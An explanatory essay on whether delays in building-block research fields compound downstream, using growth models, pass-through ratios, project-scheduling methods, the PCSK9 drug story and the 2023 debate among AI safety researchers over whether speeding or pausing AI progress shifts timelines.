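# Do Delays in a Building-Block Field Compound into Large Downstream Slowdowns?

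## What does it mean for a delay in a building-block field to compound?

A building-block field produces results that many other fields or projects need as inputs. For example, biologists use microscopes that physicists designed and statistical tests that mathematicians worked out, and an engineer who builds a translation app uses software and trained models that other people made. Work that supplies an input is upstream, and work that needs it is downstream. The same people can be both upstream and downstream, as chip makers are when they supply AI developers and buy from the firms that build the machines for printing circuits on silicon.

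A budget cut, a ban on a line of experiments, or a shortage of a key machine can delay a building-block field. Downstream researchers then wait, find a workaround, or turn to other work. People often say that such delays "compound", a term from banking, where interest earns further interest and a small sum grows large. Applied to research, the word covers several different claims, and a delay can compound in one sense but not in another.

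### Two building blocks

Genome sequencing, which reads the order of the chemical letters in DNA, is a building block for drug research because it helps researchers find drug targets. A target is what a drug acts on, usually a protein in the body, and a company needs one to design a drug. *Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome* quotes the consortium that published the draft human genome in 2001, which expected the complete list of human genes and proteins to "greatly expand the search for suitable drug targets".

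One cholesterol treatment shows how sequencing can lead to a medicine. In 2003 Abifadel and colleagues studied French families who had severe inherited high cholesterol but normal copies of the two genes already known to cause it. They traced the disease to mutations in a third gene, PCSK9. Two years later, according to *A narrative review of PCSK9 inhibitors*, data from the Dallas Heart Study linked mutations that disable the same gene to very low cholesterol and much less heart disease. If people do well with a disabled copy of the gene, a drug that blocks its protein might help people without the mutation. *Successful Genetic Screening and Creating Awareness of Familial Hypercholesterolemia* recounts that companies developed antibodies to block the protein and regulators approved them in 2015.

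Sequencing was only one input. The work also drew on mouse experiments, the protein's crystal structure (determined in 2007), methods for making antibodies and clinical trials. A drug programme can also go ahead without a genetic lead, but *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) estimates that drug mechanisms with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without. So losing a building block may lead to more failures, and only indirectly to lost time.

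In AI, a comparable building block is the model architecture, the design that determines which calculations a neural network performs and how its parts connect. In 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, an architecture in which the network weighs each word of a text against the others. Developers have since used it for the models behind chatbots and coding assistants, and many smaller companies sell products built on those models without working on the architecture themselves. All of them also depend on compute, the computing power used to train AI models and run experiments on them.

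### Three things people mean by "compound"

Saying that a delay compounds may mean that each later milestone slips by more than the original delay. For example, sequencing might come a year late, the drug two years late, and the treatment that builds on the drug four years late. This sense of compounding is about the time gap, which is how much later a milestone arrives than it otherwise would have.

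Another speaker may use "compound" to mean that the technology falls further and further behind the level it would have reached, in speed, accuracy or whatever measure matters. The level gap is the size of this shortfall at a given date.

"Compound" can also mean that one delay slows many fields at once. Late sequencing machines hold up cancer research, crop breeding and epidemic tracking, and the number of fields affected grows as more come to rely on sequencing.

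A delay's effect can be measured in time or in level of performance. Suppose a technology's performance doubles every year, starting from 1 unit in year 0. In year 2, all work on it stops for one year, then resumes at the old pace.

| Year | Performance without the halt | Performance with the halt | Level gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
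| 6 | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 512 |

The gap in the last column doubles every year, but the technology reaches every milestone one year late. It reaches 8 units in year 4 instead of year 3, 64 units in year 7 instead of year 6, and 1,024 units in year 11 instead of year 10.

Without the halt, performance in year *t* is 2^*t*. After the halt it is 2^(*t* − 1), so the gap in level is 2^*t* − 2^(*t* − 1) = 2^(*t* − 1), which doubles every year. The technology reaches a level *L* in year log₂ *L* without the halt and in year log₂ *L* + 1 with it, so the delay is one year whatever *L* is. The proportional gap is also constant, because the halted technology is always at half the level it would have reached.

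In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2022) run the same thought experiment on a whole economy. They imagine that all investment in innovation stops for one year, then resumes with exactly the same projects where they left off. The economy reaches each level of productivity one year later than it would have, so incomes in every later year are lower by one year's growth, or about 1.8% in the United States. That is $900 on an income of $50,000, and $1,800 once incomes have doubled, although the economy is still just one year behind. Both figures assume that work resumes at its old pace with its old results, so anyone who thinks that delays lengthen has to explain which part of that assumption fails.

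A delay can also affect many fields without compounding. Suppose ten fields each lose a year because sequencing is late. Together they lose ten years of work, and the harm may be very large, but no field is more than a year behind. A project that needs results from three of these fields, each a year late, also waits only one year, because it waits for all three at the same time.

The time gap and the level gap are easy to confuse. Commenters on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a 2023 post about AI, disagreed about whether a small early gain in an exponential process makes the end point arrive much sooner or only raises the curve.

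### How long the delay lasts, and whom it hits

The halt in the doubling example was a one-off delay, an interruption of fixed length after which work resumes. A lasting slowdown is a permanent reduction in the level or growth of research effort. Research effort here means the people, money and computing that go into research per unit of time.

Suppose that in year 2, instead of halting the effort for twelve months, funders cut it permanently, and the technology doubles every two years from then on. It reaches 8 units one year late, 64 units four years late and 1,024 units eight years late. The delay keeps growing only because the cut is still in effect, so this is not a short delay that has amplified itself. In their other thought experiment, Jones and Summers stop innovation forever, and productivity then stays at the same level, so later milestones never arrive.

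Estimates for a short stop may not apply to a long one. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, models a one-year pause in science and assumes that inventors would make do in the meantime with worthwhile ideas that earlier scientists had left unexplored. He believes that growth would slow very dramatically in the long run if science shut down permanently. A real interruption can also cause both a one-off delay and a lasting slowdown, as when a laboratory closes for a year and loses half its staff to other jobs.

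A delay can also shrink over time. Catch-up is progress that speeds up after an interruption and recovers some of the lost time. If the technology in the table doubled every six months once work resumed, it would reach 8 units half a year late and 16 units on time. Because the length of the delay depends on the milestone, a statement about delay needs to specify which milestone it concerns.

A delayed field may be able to catch up if it has an overhang, meaning unused resources or knowledge that build up during a restriction and permit rapid progress when it ends. The standard example is a legal cap on the compute that developers may use to train a model. Chips can keep improving under the cap, so developers may be able to jump to far larger training runs when it lifts. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, describes two simplified possibilities in *Cruxes for overhang*. Either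 developers return to an underlying curve of progress after a pause, or progress resumes at its old rate and a pause of length *t* delays progress by *t*.

The effect of a delay also depends on whether it stops one team (a single-team delay) or every team at once (a common delay). This matters because of parallel discovery, in which two or more teams reach the same result independently. If one of five laboratories working on a new architecture closes for a year, another may publish an equivalent result a month after the first would have, and companies downstream will hardly notice, though the closed laboratory may lose its lead. If all five close, nobody is left to produce the result.

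### The pass-through ratio

The pass-through ratio, which is the downstream delay divided by the upstream delay, captures much of this. If the genetic findings on PCSK9 had come a year later and regulators had still approved the antibodies when they did in 2015, the ratio would be 0. If approval had come six months later, the ratio would be 0.5. A twelve-month delay would make it 1, and a three-year delay would make it 3. A ratio below 1 means that downstream work absorbs at least part of the delay, and a ratio of 1 means that the delay passes on in full. Above 1, the delay grows, which is what "compound" means when applied to dates.

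Economists use the same idea for prices. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a report for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, defines absolute pass-through as the degree to which a change in a firm's costs changes its prices. If a baker's costs rise by 10 pence a loaf and the price rises by 6, the rate is 60%. A firm with a rate below 100% absorbs part of the change, and a firm with a rate above 100% amplifies it. The rate for a supply chain is the product of the rates at its stages. Rates for delays multiply in the same way. If half of a delay in sequencing passes to the search for targets, and four fifths of that passes on to approved drugs, the overall ratio is 0.4.

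The economic case also has a counterpart to the number of teams. RBB Economics finds that when costs rise for only one firm in a perfectly competitive market, that firm cannot pass the increase on, because its customers can buy elsewhere. An industry-wide increase can be passed on. But the analogy is limited, because the shape of demand or of costs pushes price pass-through above 100%, and a delay that grows must have some other cause.

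The simplest reason for a ratio below 1 is slack, the time by which an input can be late without holding up the work that needs it. Project managers also call it float, and the US Government Accountability Office's *Best Practice 7* treats the two words as synonyms. Suppose a drug company is waiting for a gene sequence but could not begin its trials for another nine months anyway, because its factory is unfinished. A sequence that comes twelve months late then delays the trials by three months, a ratio of 0.25. One that comes twenty-four months late delays them by fifteen, a ratio of about 0.6. So the ratio for a field depends on the length of the delay.

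With no slack, any delay moves the finish date by an equal amount, according to GAO's *Definitions of Total Float and Free Float*, so the ratio is 1. In an example on the same page, a task slips two days and makes the next task start two days late, but the project still finishes on time. The ratio is 1 when measured at the next task and 0 at the end of the project.

Ratios above 1 require some further mechanism, such as a fixed calendar. Good launch windows to Mars open about every 26 months, so an instrument that is ready a month too late can delay a probe's launch by more than two years.

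A delay is also different from a lag. Clancy assumes that a piece of science takes about 20 years to become technology in the leading economies and another 54 to reach the average person in the world. Those 74 years would pass with or without a pause, so they are not evidence about the ratio, which depends on how much later something happens than it otherwise would have.

### Who needs the answer

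Forecasters need a pass-through ratio to estimate how much a late input will delay whatever depends on it. If a new chip factory opens six months late, a forecaster who assumes a ratio of 0.3 pushes back the predicted arrival of the next AI model by about two months, while one who assumes a ratio of 2 pushes it back by a year.

Research funders need the ratio of downstream delay to upstream delay to work out what a year of upstream work is worth. Clancy's model gives one estimate. He assumes that 30% of the value of technological progress comes from inventions that cite science directly, and that a one-year pause in science would halve their contribution. He also assumes that another 50% comes from inventions that rely on science indirectly, which would lose a fifth of their contribution, and that the remaining 20% would lose nothing. The total loss is 25% of one year's progress, or about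 three months, which implies a ratio of roughly 0.25. Clancy says that he chose the halving "a bit arbitrarily". A funder who assumed a ratio of 1 would value the same year of science about four times as highly, at least for its effect on incomes.

People debating whether to pause AI also need this ratio, and more urgently since OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training in 2026. Supporters of a pause want time for safety research and for governments to prepare. A shared ten-month pause delays the systems that supporters worry about by ten months if the ratio is 1, but by only two if developers recover the other eight through catch-up.

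## Does exponential growth make an early delay longer?

In the doubling example above, a one-year halt made every later milestone one year late, even though the gap in performance doubled every year. So exponential growth alone does not lengthen a delay. Many people intuitively expect that it does, and AI safety researchers argued about this publicly in February 2023. Some had in mind growth that feeds on itself, while others had in mind growth that depends on a rising supply of money, people and chips. A pause affects the two differently.

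### The argument of February 2023

On 15 February 2023, the London AI safety company Conjecture published *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It argued against the common claim that work making AI more capable is defensible because somebody else would soon do it anyway. One of its examples was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the answers they prefer. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had written that developers would almost certainly have used RLHF eventually, whoever worked on it first. Conjecture replied that small steps matter even if they come only slightly early, because progress looks exponential until researchers have exhausted an approach.

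The post illustrates this with a hypothetical graph of two rising curves, one starting slightly above the other. A red line marks the arrival of the first "lethal" AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do), and the upper curve reaches it much sooner. The post is about speeding AI up, but by the same reasoning, a small early loss should delay that arrival by much longer.

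Rohin Shah, a research scientist on DeepMind's AGI safety team, disputed that the increase in the graph was small, reading it as a third to a half of the time left before the catastrophe. He thought that to have an effect that large, a researcher would need something like a training method that matched the performance of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, using only the compute of its much smaller predecessor, GPT-2. Another commenter measured the curves and found the upper one about twice as high as the lower. The same commenter noted that if a jump brings AGI in 10 years instead of 15, the jump was worth five years of progress.

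Conjecture said it meant the graph only as a reminder that effects compound, and gave an example. If a discovery today attracts an extra $2 billion of investment in AI, and that sum grows by 20% a year, it will be about $12 billion after ten years. The same investment made later would have less time to grow.

Shah replied with an equation, d*C*/d*t* = *kC*, in which capability *C* grows at a rate proportional to its current level. In that case, he wrote, "there is nothing to be gained by thinking about compounding". To find how much time a discovery saves, one only needs to estimate how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress. He also asked why the discovery should be worth the same $2 billion now and later.

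Suppose the field spends $10 billion this year and its spending grows by 20% a year. An extra $2 billion now would raise spending to $12 billion, a level the field would otherwise reach in a year. Ten years later, it would spend $74 billion instead of $62 billion. The gap would have grown from $2 billion to more than $12 billion, but the field would still be exactly one year ahead. If the extra $2 billion came in year ten instead, it would put the field only about two months ahead. Conjecture is right that a fixed sum buys more time when the field is small. But it does not follow that the time gained keeps growing afterwards, which would have to happen for a small early step to bring the end much closer.

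Another commenter thought early improvements obviously have bigger effects later on, but was unsure whether they also shorten the wait by more than the original gain. The commenter agreed that they do not under exponential growth, but suggested that they might under hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Shah said he cared only about the length of the wait.

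### Christiano's half-year

Christiano objected instead that faster progress now tends to lead to slower progress later, which he called "a really strong bet". He suggested, as a plausible figure, that making AI look one year better today would bring the overall timeline forward by about half a year. If delays work the same way, a one-year delay today would push the timeline back by about half a year, a pass-through ratio of 0.5.

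On this view, the rest of the year disappears because much else has to happen before advanced AI arrives. Investors increase their spending gradually, chips improve, people train for the field and companies build products. Better AI can speed these up, but each also takes time of its own. In another comment he estimated that AI research makes up under 30% of everything that shortens the wait. He also expected the effect to vary by type of research. If RLHF had been overlooked at first, for example, someone would have thought of it soon afterward, because the idea is fairly obvious and needs no long preparation.

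Christiano argued that faster progress does less harm than it seems to, though he was not recommending it and thought it had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3. If AI safety researchers lose a year now but regain half a year later, when they can do twice as much good per year, the regained time makes up for the loss.

Conjecture answered that he was treating the present approach to AI as inevitable. Researchers might have spent the same years on symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules, or on many small networks that each solve part of a problem. In Conjecture's view, GPT-2 and GPT-3 determined which approach the field took by drawing attention to large language models. If so, delaying those two models might have led the field to a different approach. A pass-through ratio cannot describe that outcome, because the later milestones would be different.

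The two sides also disagreed about a real delay in the spread of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, knew the technique for a few years before it spread, and this delay "drastically slowed down progress". One commenter doubted the story and thought the delay had almost no effect. The commenter said that laboratories had often discussed the idea and that it became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it. Conjecture replied that the technique made models more impressive, which attracted investment, and that investment compounds. Neither side had data on when laboratories would have adopted the technique otherwise.

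A researcher at AI Impacts did bring some data. The researcher's best guess was that Christiano was right, but the group's preliminary work pointed the other way. It compared two simple pictures of progress:

- An underlying trend depends only on the date, and the technologies that people build scatter around it. A breakthrough today does not change what to expect in ten years, so progress after it looks slow until the trend catches up. A delay would disappear in the same way, and the ratio would fall to 0.
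- There is no underlying trend. Advances arrive at random and each improves the technology by a random amount, so a large one brings every later milestone closer for good. If all advances stopped for a year, every later one would come a year late, and the ratio would be 1.

In the group's data on AI and other technologies, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the proportional rate of later progress. This fits random arrivals and is weak evidence against Christiano's guess. The dataset was small and probably incomplete, and nobody had done rigorous statistics on it. The trends were also mostly exponential, so a technology near its limits might behave differently. In addition, either the researcher's statement of this result or the sentence just before it probably contains a mistake. In that earlier sentence, the researcher writes that the group did not find evidence that the size of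 an advance was independent of the time since the last one, which would hardly support the conclusion.

The researcher personally favoured another idea, that advances come from a limited stock, so finding one early leaves fewer for later. AI Impacts did not examine this idea because the progress in its data was not slowing down.

### If progress depends only on the level reached

Mathematics can settle part of this argument. Let *A* be the level of a technology, and suppose that the speed of progress depends on that level and on nothing else:

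d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*)

Here *f* can be any function that stays positive. Shah's equation is one example, with *f*(*A*) = *kA*.

At level *A*, a small step d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*). Adding up the steps from the present level *A*₀ to a milestone *L* gives the total time:

*T* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to *L*

This sum does not depend on the date. If researchers stop for a time *δ* and then resume from the same level, they still need a time *T* to reach *L*, so they arrive exactly *δ* late. They reach every later milestone *δ* late too, so the pass-through ratio is 1.

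Hyperbolic growth does not make an early delay longer either. Suppose a technology starts at level 1, its first doubling takes four years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. It reaches level 2 after 4 years, level 4 after 6, level 8 after 7 and level 16 after 7.5. Mathematically, it becomes infinite after 8 years. A one-year pause at the start moves all of these dates back by one year, so the level becomes infinite after 9 years instead.

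The gap in level grows much larger. Seven and a half years after the start, the delayed technology is at a third of the level it would have reached without the delay. Five months later it is at about a thirteenth, though it is still one year behind.

The value of a breakthrough here depends on when it comes. A breakthrough that doubles the technology's level at the start saves the field the four years that the doubling would have taken, while one in year 6 saves only one year. With ordinary exponential growth, a doubling saves the same amount of time whenever it comes. Under either kind of growth, the time saved does not increase after the breakthrough.

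Progress that follows an S-curve, rising quickly and then levelling off, obeys the same rule as long as its speed depends only on the level already reached. Separate delays also add up, as do separate accelerations. Conjecture correctly warned that small accelerations would quickly mount if every safety researcher dismissed their own as harmless. If ten researchers each bring the field forward by a month, the total is ten months, whether or not growth is exponential.

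### If effort grows from outside

Christiano had in mind processes that keep going while part of the research stands still. To allow for them, suppose that research effort at date *t* is *s*(*t*), and that governments, investors and chip makers determine it without regard to the technology's level. Progress is then

d*A*/d*t* = *s*(*t*) · *h*(*A*)

where *h*(*A*) is the progress that one unit of effort produces at level *A*. Rearranging gives d*A*/*h*(*A*) = *s*(*t*) d*t*. The left side, added up from *A*₀ to *L*, is a fixed total of effort that the milestone requires. Researchers reach the milestone when their accumulated effort reaches that total.

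A pause therefore delays a milestone by roughly the effort lost divided by the effort being spent per year when the milestone is due. If 100 researchers stop for a year, they lose 100 researcher-years of work. If 400 people are working on the problem when the milestone is due, they make up that loss in three months.

For effort that grows at a steady rate *g*, so that *s*(*t*) = *s*₀e^(*gt*), the delay has an exact formula. A pause that begins at *t*₀ and lasts for *δ* costs

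(*s*₀/*g*) · e^(*gt*₀) · (e^(*gδ*) − 1)

units of effort. A milestone that was due at *t* now arrives at *t* + *D*, and the effort between those two dates has to equal the effort lost. That extra effort is (*s*₀/*g*) · e^(*gt*) · (e^(*gD*) − 1). Setting the two amounts equal and solving for *D* gives

*D* = (1/*g*) · ln(1 + e^(−*g*(*t* − *t*₀)) · (e^(*gδ*) − 1))

When effort doubles every year, *g* is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the formula for a one-year pause simplifies to *D* = log₂(1 + 2^(−(*t* − *t*₀))). A milestone due one year after the pause began comes about 7 months late. One due after two years comes 4 months late, one due after three years comes 2 months late, and one due after five years comes about two weeks late. Once the delay is fairly short, it halves each time effort doubles.

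Christiano's half-year figure is consistent with this for a milestone due about fifteen months after the pause starts. It cannot hold for all milestones, because the ratio keeps falling as milestones get further away.

Doubling the length of a pause more than doubles the delay, because more work would have been done in the second half of the pause than in the first. If effort doubles every year, a milestone due three years after the pause begins arrives two months late after a one-year pause and five and a half months late after a two-year pause.

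How much of the delay is absorbed also depends heavily on how fast effort grows. If effort grows by only 1% a year, which is still exponential growth, a milestone due ten years after the start of a one-year pause comes almost eleven months late.

The ratio can exceed 1 if effort is falling. Suppose a field spends $100 million a year and its funding will halve next year whatever happens. If researchers stop work this year, they lose $100 million of effort and then need two years at $50 million a year to make it up. A one-year pause therefore delays milestones due after the cut by two years. A field that loses the last year of a generous grant is in this position.

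### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that outside effort keeps growing during the pause, so that researchers return to the budgets and machines they would have had without it (a full overhang). This assumption may fail in practice, for example if chip makers lack customers and postpone new factories. If outside effort stops growing for the length of the pause, every later budget and milestone is delayed by that same length, and the ratio is again 1.

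The formula also counts effort unused during the pause as lost. That is reasonable for an idle computer or a researcher who takes another job for a year, but a foundation can save its money. If it later spends that year's grant money on top of its normal budget, researchers recover more of the lost time than the formula predicts.

A more doubtful assumption is that doubling the effort always doubles the progress. If an experiment takes six months and the next one depends on its result, a laboratory cannot do both in six months by hiring more people. Such sequential work makes catching up slower than the formula suggests. Christiano chose half a year for a similar reason. He thought that training people and building products take time even when everyone is in a hurry.

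### Permanent cuts

A one-off delay does not grow after it ends, but a lasting slowdown keeps reducing effort. Whether the resulting delay grows forever depends on what funders cut.

The table shows the delay, in months, caused by each of three interventions in a field where effort would otherwise double every year. In one, all work stops for a year. In another, funders permanently cut effort to 10% below its normal path, but it still doubles every year. In the last, they cut the growth rate by 10%, so effort doubles about every thirteen months.

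| Milestone originally due after | One-year pause | Effort 10% lower | Growth of effort 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 years | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 5 years | 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| 10 years | under 0.1 | 1.8 | 11.3 |
| 20 years | under 0.1 | 1.8 | 24.6 |

With a permanent 10% cut in the level of effort, the delay settles at (1/*g*) · ln(1/0.9), which is about 0.15 years when effort doubles yearly. Cutting a budget by a tenth in such a field returns it to its level of about eight weeks earlier, and it stays eight weeks behind. The slower growth rate hardly matters in the first year, but it later causes a much longer delay than the pause does, and that delay keeps growing.

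The effects in the first year are therefore a poor guide to what follows. A one-year pause on AI would have quick results, but much of the effect would soon fade if chips and budgets kept growing in the meantime. Slower growth in compute would have little visible effect at first. The blogger joelbkr assumes in *Straight lines on graphs*, "perhaps overly aggressively", that compute ultimately limits all progress in algorithms, the methods by which AI systems learn and calculate. If that is even partly true, slower growth in compute would also slow progress in algorithms.

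In a field whose effort is not growing, by contrast, a constant-size team that permanently loses 10% of its people needs 10 years to do what it would have done in 9, and 20 years to do what it would have done in 18, so the delay grows by more than a month every year. A one-year pause delays all of this team's later milestones by a full year. A field needs growth in outside effort to absorb a pause or a smaller budget.

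### When ideas get harder to find

The equation for outside effort is close to one that economists use for whole economies. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), the economist Charles Jones wrote down a model in which new ideas come from researchers and the supply of researchers grows with the population. In simplified notation it is

d*A*/d*t* = *a* · *L*^*λ* · *A*^*φ*

*A* is now the stock of ideas, *L* is the number of researchers, and *a* is a constant. The exponent *λ* allows for duplicated work. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas in a year, and if it is 1/2 they produce only about 1.4 times as many.

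The exponent *φ* describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. When *φ* is positive, past discoveries help, as microscopes help biologists. When it is negative, earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries, and each new one takes more work. When *φ* is 0, the two effects cancel out.

Earlier models set *φ* to 1, so that a constant number of researchers could keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever, and more researchers would make it grow faster. Jones objected that the number of researchers in the United States had risen severalfold since 1950 without a matching rise in growth, so he took *φ* to be less than 1. Raising technology by another 1% then takes effort proportional to *A*^(1 − *φ*), which increases as technology advances. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find, and often write *β* for 1 − *φ*. If *β* is 1/2, a technology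 that has become four times as good needs twice as much effort for its next 1%.

Dividing the equation by *A* gives the growth rate of technology, *a* · *L*^*λ* / *A*^(1 − *φ*). For this rate to stay constant, the numerator and denominator must grow at the same rate. So if the number of researchers grows at rate *n*, technology grows at *λn*/(1 − *φ*) in the long run. With *λ* = 1 and 1% more researchers every year, technology grows by 2% a year if *φ* = 1/2 and by 0.5% if *φ* = −1. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because growth comes from research inside the model, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which is set outside it.

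A delay does not make a milestone due on a given date any later when ideas are harder to find, because *φ* does not appear in the formula for the delay. It is part of *h*(*A*), which determines how much effort a milestone needs and therefore when it is due. If effort grows at the same rate in two fields, milestones that were due on the same date arrive equally late, even if ideas have become much harder to find in one of the fields.

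*φ* does affect the level gap. If *φ* = 1/2 and effort doubles every year, the level is proportional to the square of all the effort spent so far. In this example, the level is 1 when a one-year pause begins.

| Years after pause began | Level without pause | Level with pause | Level gap | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 7 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 64 | 49 | 15 | 2.0 |
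| 5 | 1,024 | 961 | 63 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,046,529 | 2,047 | under 0.1 |

The level gap roughly doubles every year, as it did in the first example of a halted technology, but here the delay shrinks to almost nothing. So a growing level gap is not by itself evidence that the delay in dates compounds.

Duplicated work slows the recovery. If the number of researchers doubles every year but *λ* is 1/2, their useful effort doubles only every two years. A one-year pause then delays a milestone by about 9 months if it was due one year after the pause began, 6.5 months if it was due after two years, and 5 months if it was due after three.

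Across a whole economy, the number of researchers may grow by about 1% a year. In Jones's model, a permanent 10% cut in their number would then leave the long-run growth rate unchanged, but technology would end up more than ten years behind its old path. The delay is eight weeks for a field that doubles its research effort every year.

### When progress pays for its own research

Effort does not always come from outside. An AI company sells access to its current models and spends the income on the next ones, and AI systems increasingly help to write the code for their successors. Suppose that effort rises with the level of the technology, in proportion to *A*^*θ*. In place of the outside effort in Jones's equation, this gives

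d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*^(*φ* + *θ*)

where *c* is a constant. Growth is hyperbolic if *φ* + *θ* is greater than 1, exponential if it equals 1, and slower than exponential if it is less than 1. In every one of these cases, however, the speed of progress again depends only on the level reached. While the technology stands still, so does the income that pays for research, and no extra effort builds up outside. The pass-through ratio goes back to exactly 1.

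Conjecture's best argument here was its claim that chain-of-thought prompting had impressed investors and so attracted money for further progress. If investment follows progress in this way, a late discovery also delays investment, and the field has less chance of making up the time. Christiano's half-year estimate would then be too low. But however strong this feedback is, it can only stop the delay from shrinking, not turn a one-year pause into a two-year delay.

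Most fields probably lie somewhere in between. For example, governments and chip makers may increase the supply of effort every year, while better technology multiplies whatever they supply. The formula for outside effort still works if *g* includes only the growth that would continue during a pause. If outside growth doubles effort every two years and the rest of the growth depends on progress, a one-year pause delays milestones due one, two and three years after the pause began by about 9, 6.5 and 5 months, the same as with duplicated work.

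A delay longer than the pause itself must come from some other loss. For example, staff may leave and take their knowledge with them, or equipment may fall into disrepair. Suppose a field's speed of progress depends only on its current level, and a one-year pause erases the previous three months' progress. The field then needs three more months to recover, so every later milestone comes fifteen months late, or 1.25 times the length of the pause. If the pause also drives away half of the investors permanently, the delay depends on whether the remaining investors keep increasing their spending.

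## How does a delay pass along a chain of dependent projects?

The growth equations above treat a whole field as one quantity, but research consists of separate projects, many of which cannot start until others have finished. Since the 1950s, project managers have worked on how delays pass along such chains. Under their standard assumptions, a delay can shrink or disappear on its way downstream, but it cannot grow. Real projects sometimes break those assumptions.

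### Waiting for the last input

In the late 1950s, the chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand devised the critical path method (CPM), and the US Navy developed the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT). In both methods, a planner lists every task, how long it takes and which other tasks must finish first. A task starts when the last of those tasks is done. The chain of tasks that takes longest is the critical path, and any delay on it delays the whole project. Tasks elsewhere have slack, which means they can run late by some amount without delaying the project.

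Suppose researchers will finish a method, A, in year 3, and engineers will finish a piece of hardware, B, in year 5. A company needs both for a product that takes another two years to develop, so the product arrives in year 7. If A slips by one year, the product still arrives in year 7, because the company has to wait for B anyway. If A slips by three years, to year 6, the product arrives in year 8. A had two years of slack, so its three-year delay sets the product back by only one year, and the pass-through ratio is a third. B is on the critical path and has no slack, so if B alone slips by a year, the product does too.

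Now suppose that another method, C, can do the same job as A and will be ready in year 5.5.

| What slips | Product arrives without C | Product arrives with C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 7 |
| A, by 1 year | 7 | 7 |
| A, by 3 years | 8 | 7.5 |
| A, by 10 years | 15 | 7.5 |
| B, by 1 year | 8 | 8 |
| A and C, by 3 years each | 8 | 8 |
| A, B and C, by 3 years each | 10 | 10 |

With C available, the product is never more than six months late because of A. But C doesn't help if whatever delays A also delays C. The company may also keep waiting for A because A's developers promise to deliver it next month. It then gains nothing from C, but the product is no later than it would have been without a substitute.

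Railway engineers use the same rule. In the network described in *Max-plus (A,B)-invariant spaces and control of timed discrete event systems*, a train leaves as soon as all the conditions for its departure hold. The mathematics is called max-plus algebra because it replaces addition with taking the larger of two numbers, and multiplication with addition. According to *Max-plus modeling of traffic on passenger railway lines with a junction* (2020), this theory played a part in introducing a synchronised timetable on the Dutch railways.

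### Why the delay cannot grow

Suppose that no input is more than a time *d* late. The proof then takes four steps:

1. A project that needs several inputs would have started at some date *T*, when the last of them arrived. Each input now arrives at most *d* later than before, so all of them are there by *T* + *d*.
2. A project that can use any one of several alternatives would have started at *T*, when the first of them arrived. That alternative is now ready by *T* + *d*, so the project can start by then, or sooner if another alternative is ready.
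3. If the project's own work takes as long as before, it finishes at most *d* late.
4. Its result is an input for other projects. None of their inputs is more than *d* late either, so the first three steps apply to them too, and then to everything that depends on them.

If the inputs were due at dates *x*ᵢ and slip by *δ*ᵢ, with no *δ*ᵢ larger than *d*, then max(*x*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢ) ≤ max(*x*ᵢ) + *d*, and the same holds for min. The pass-through ratio is therefore at most 1, however long or complex the chain is.

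A delay usually shrinks as it passes along the chain, because slack at each stage absorbs part of it. If a twelve-month delay passes through three stages with three, two and four months of slack, three months remain at the end. A nine-month delay would disappear over the same stages.

The last project in a long chain can still be very late, because separate delays add up. If each of six projects in a row takes two months longer than planned, the sixth finishes a year late. If only the first project had overrun, the sixth would have finished two months late, so the first delay doesn't grow as it passes along the chain. The other ten months come from the five later projects' own delays.

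The limit applies to each downstream project separately, so the total loss can still be large if many projects wait for the same input, as with the ten fields that needed sequencing.

### When a month's delay costs more than a month

The proof depends on two assumptions, either of which can fail: that a project starts as soon as its inputs are ready, and that its own work takes no longer than before.

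Fixed windows, like those for Mars launches, can turn a short delay into a long one. Crop breeders who need seed by April and receive it in May lose a year. But if the seed is equally likely to arrive at any time of year, a one-month slip carries it past the planting date in only one case out of twelve. The slip delays planting by twelve months in that case and not at all in the others, so the average delay is one month. Windows amplify delays on average only when people plan to finish shortly before them, which people with deadlines often do. A window also adds at most one cycle, so it makes far less difference to a five-year delay than to a one-month delay.

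Queues for scarce facilities can have a similar effect. If teams use a wind tunnel in a fixed order, each starts as soon as the tunnel is free and its own model is ready, and the proof still holds. The proof fails if a late team loses its place, because a team that misses its slot by a week may then wait four months for the next free one. Another team may be able to use the empty slot and get its results early, in which case the field as a whole loses less than the late team does.

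A long wait can also make the remaining work take longer. Suppose a company has a team ready to build a product, but the method it needs is six months late. The company moves the team to other work, and when the method arrives, it spends nine months hiring and training a new team. The product is then fifteen months late, 2.5 times the original delay. If the method had been only two months late, the company might have kept the team and lost just two months. Similarly, if a grant ends before an input arrives, researchers have to apply for another before they can start.

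Rework can also make a project later than the original delay would. While a software company waits six months for a component, the phones that its app runs on may change, and its programmers may need four months to update code they had already finished. The app would then be ten months late. Ordinary CPM and PERT networks leave out rework because they contain no loops back to earlier tasks. The Graphical Evaluation and Review Technique, a method from 1966, allows such loops.

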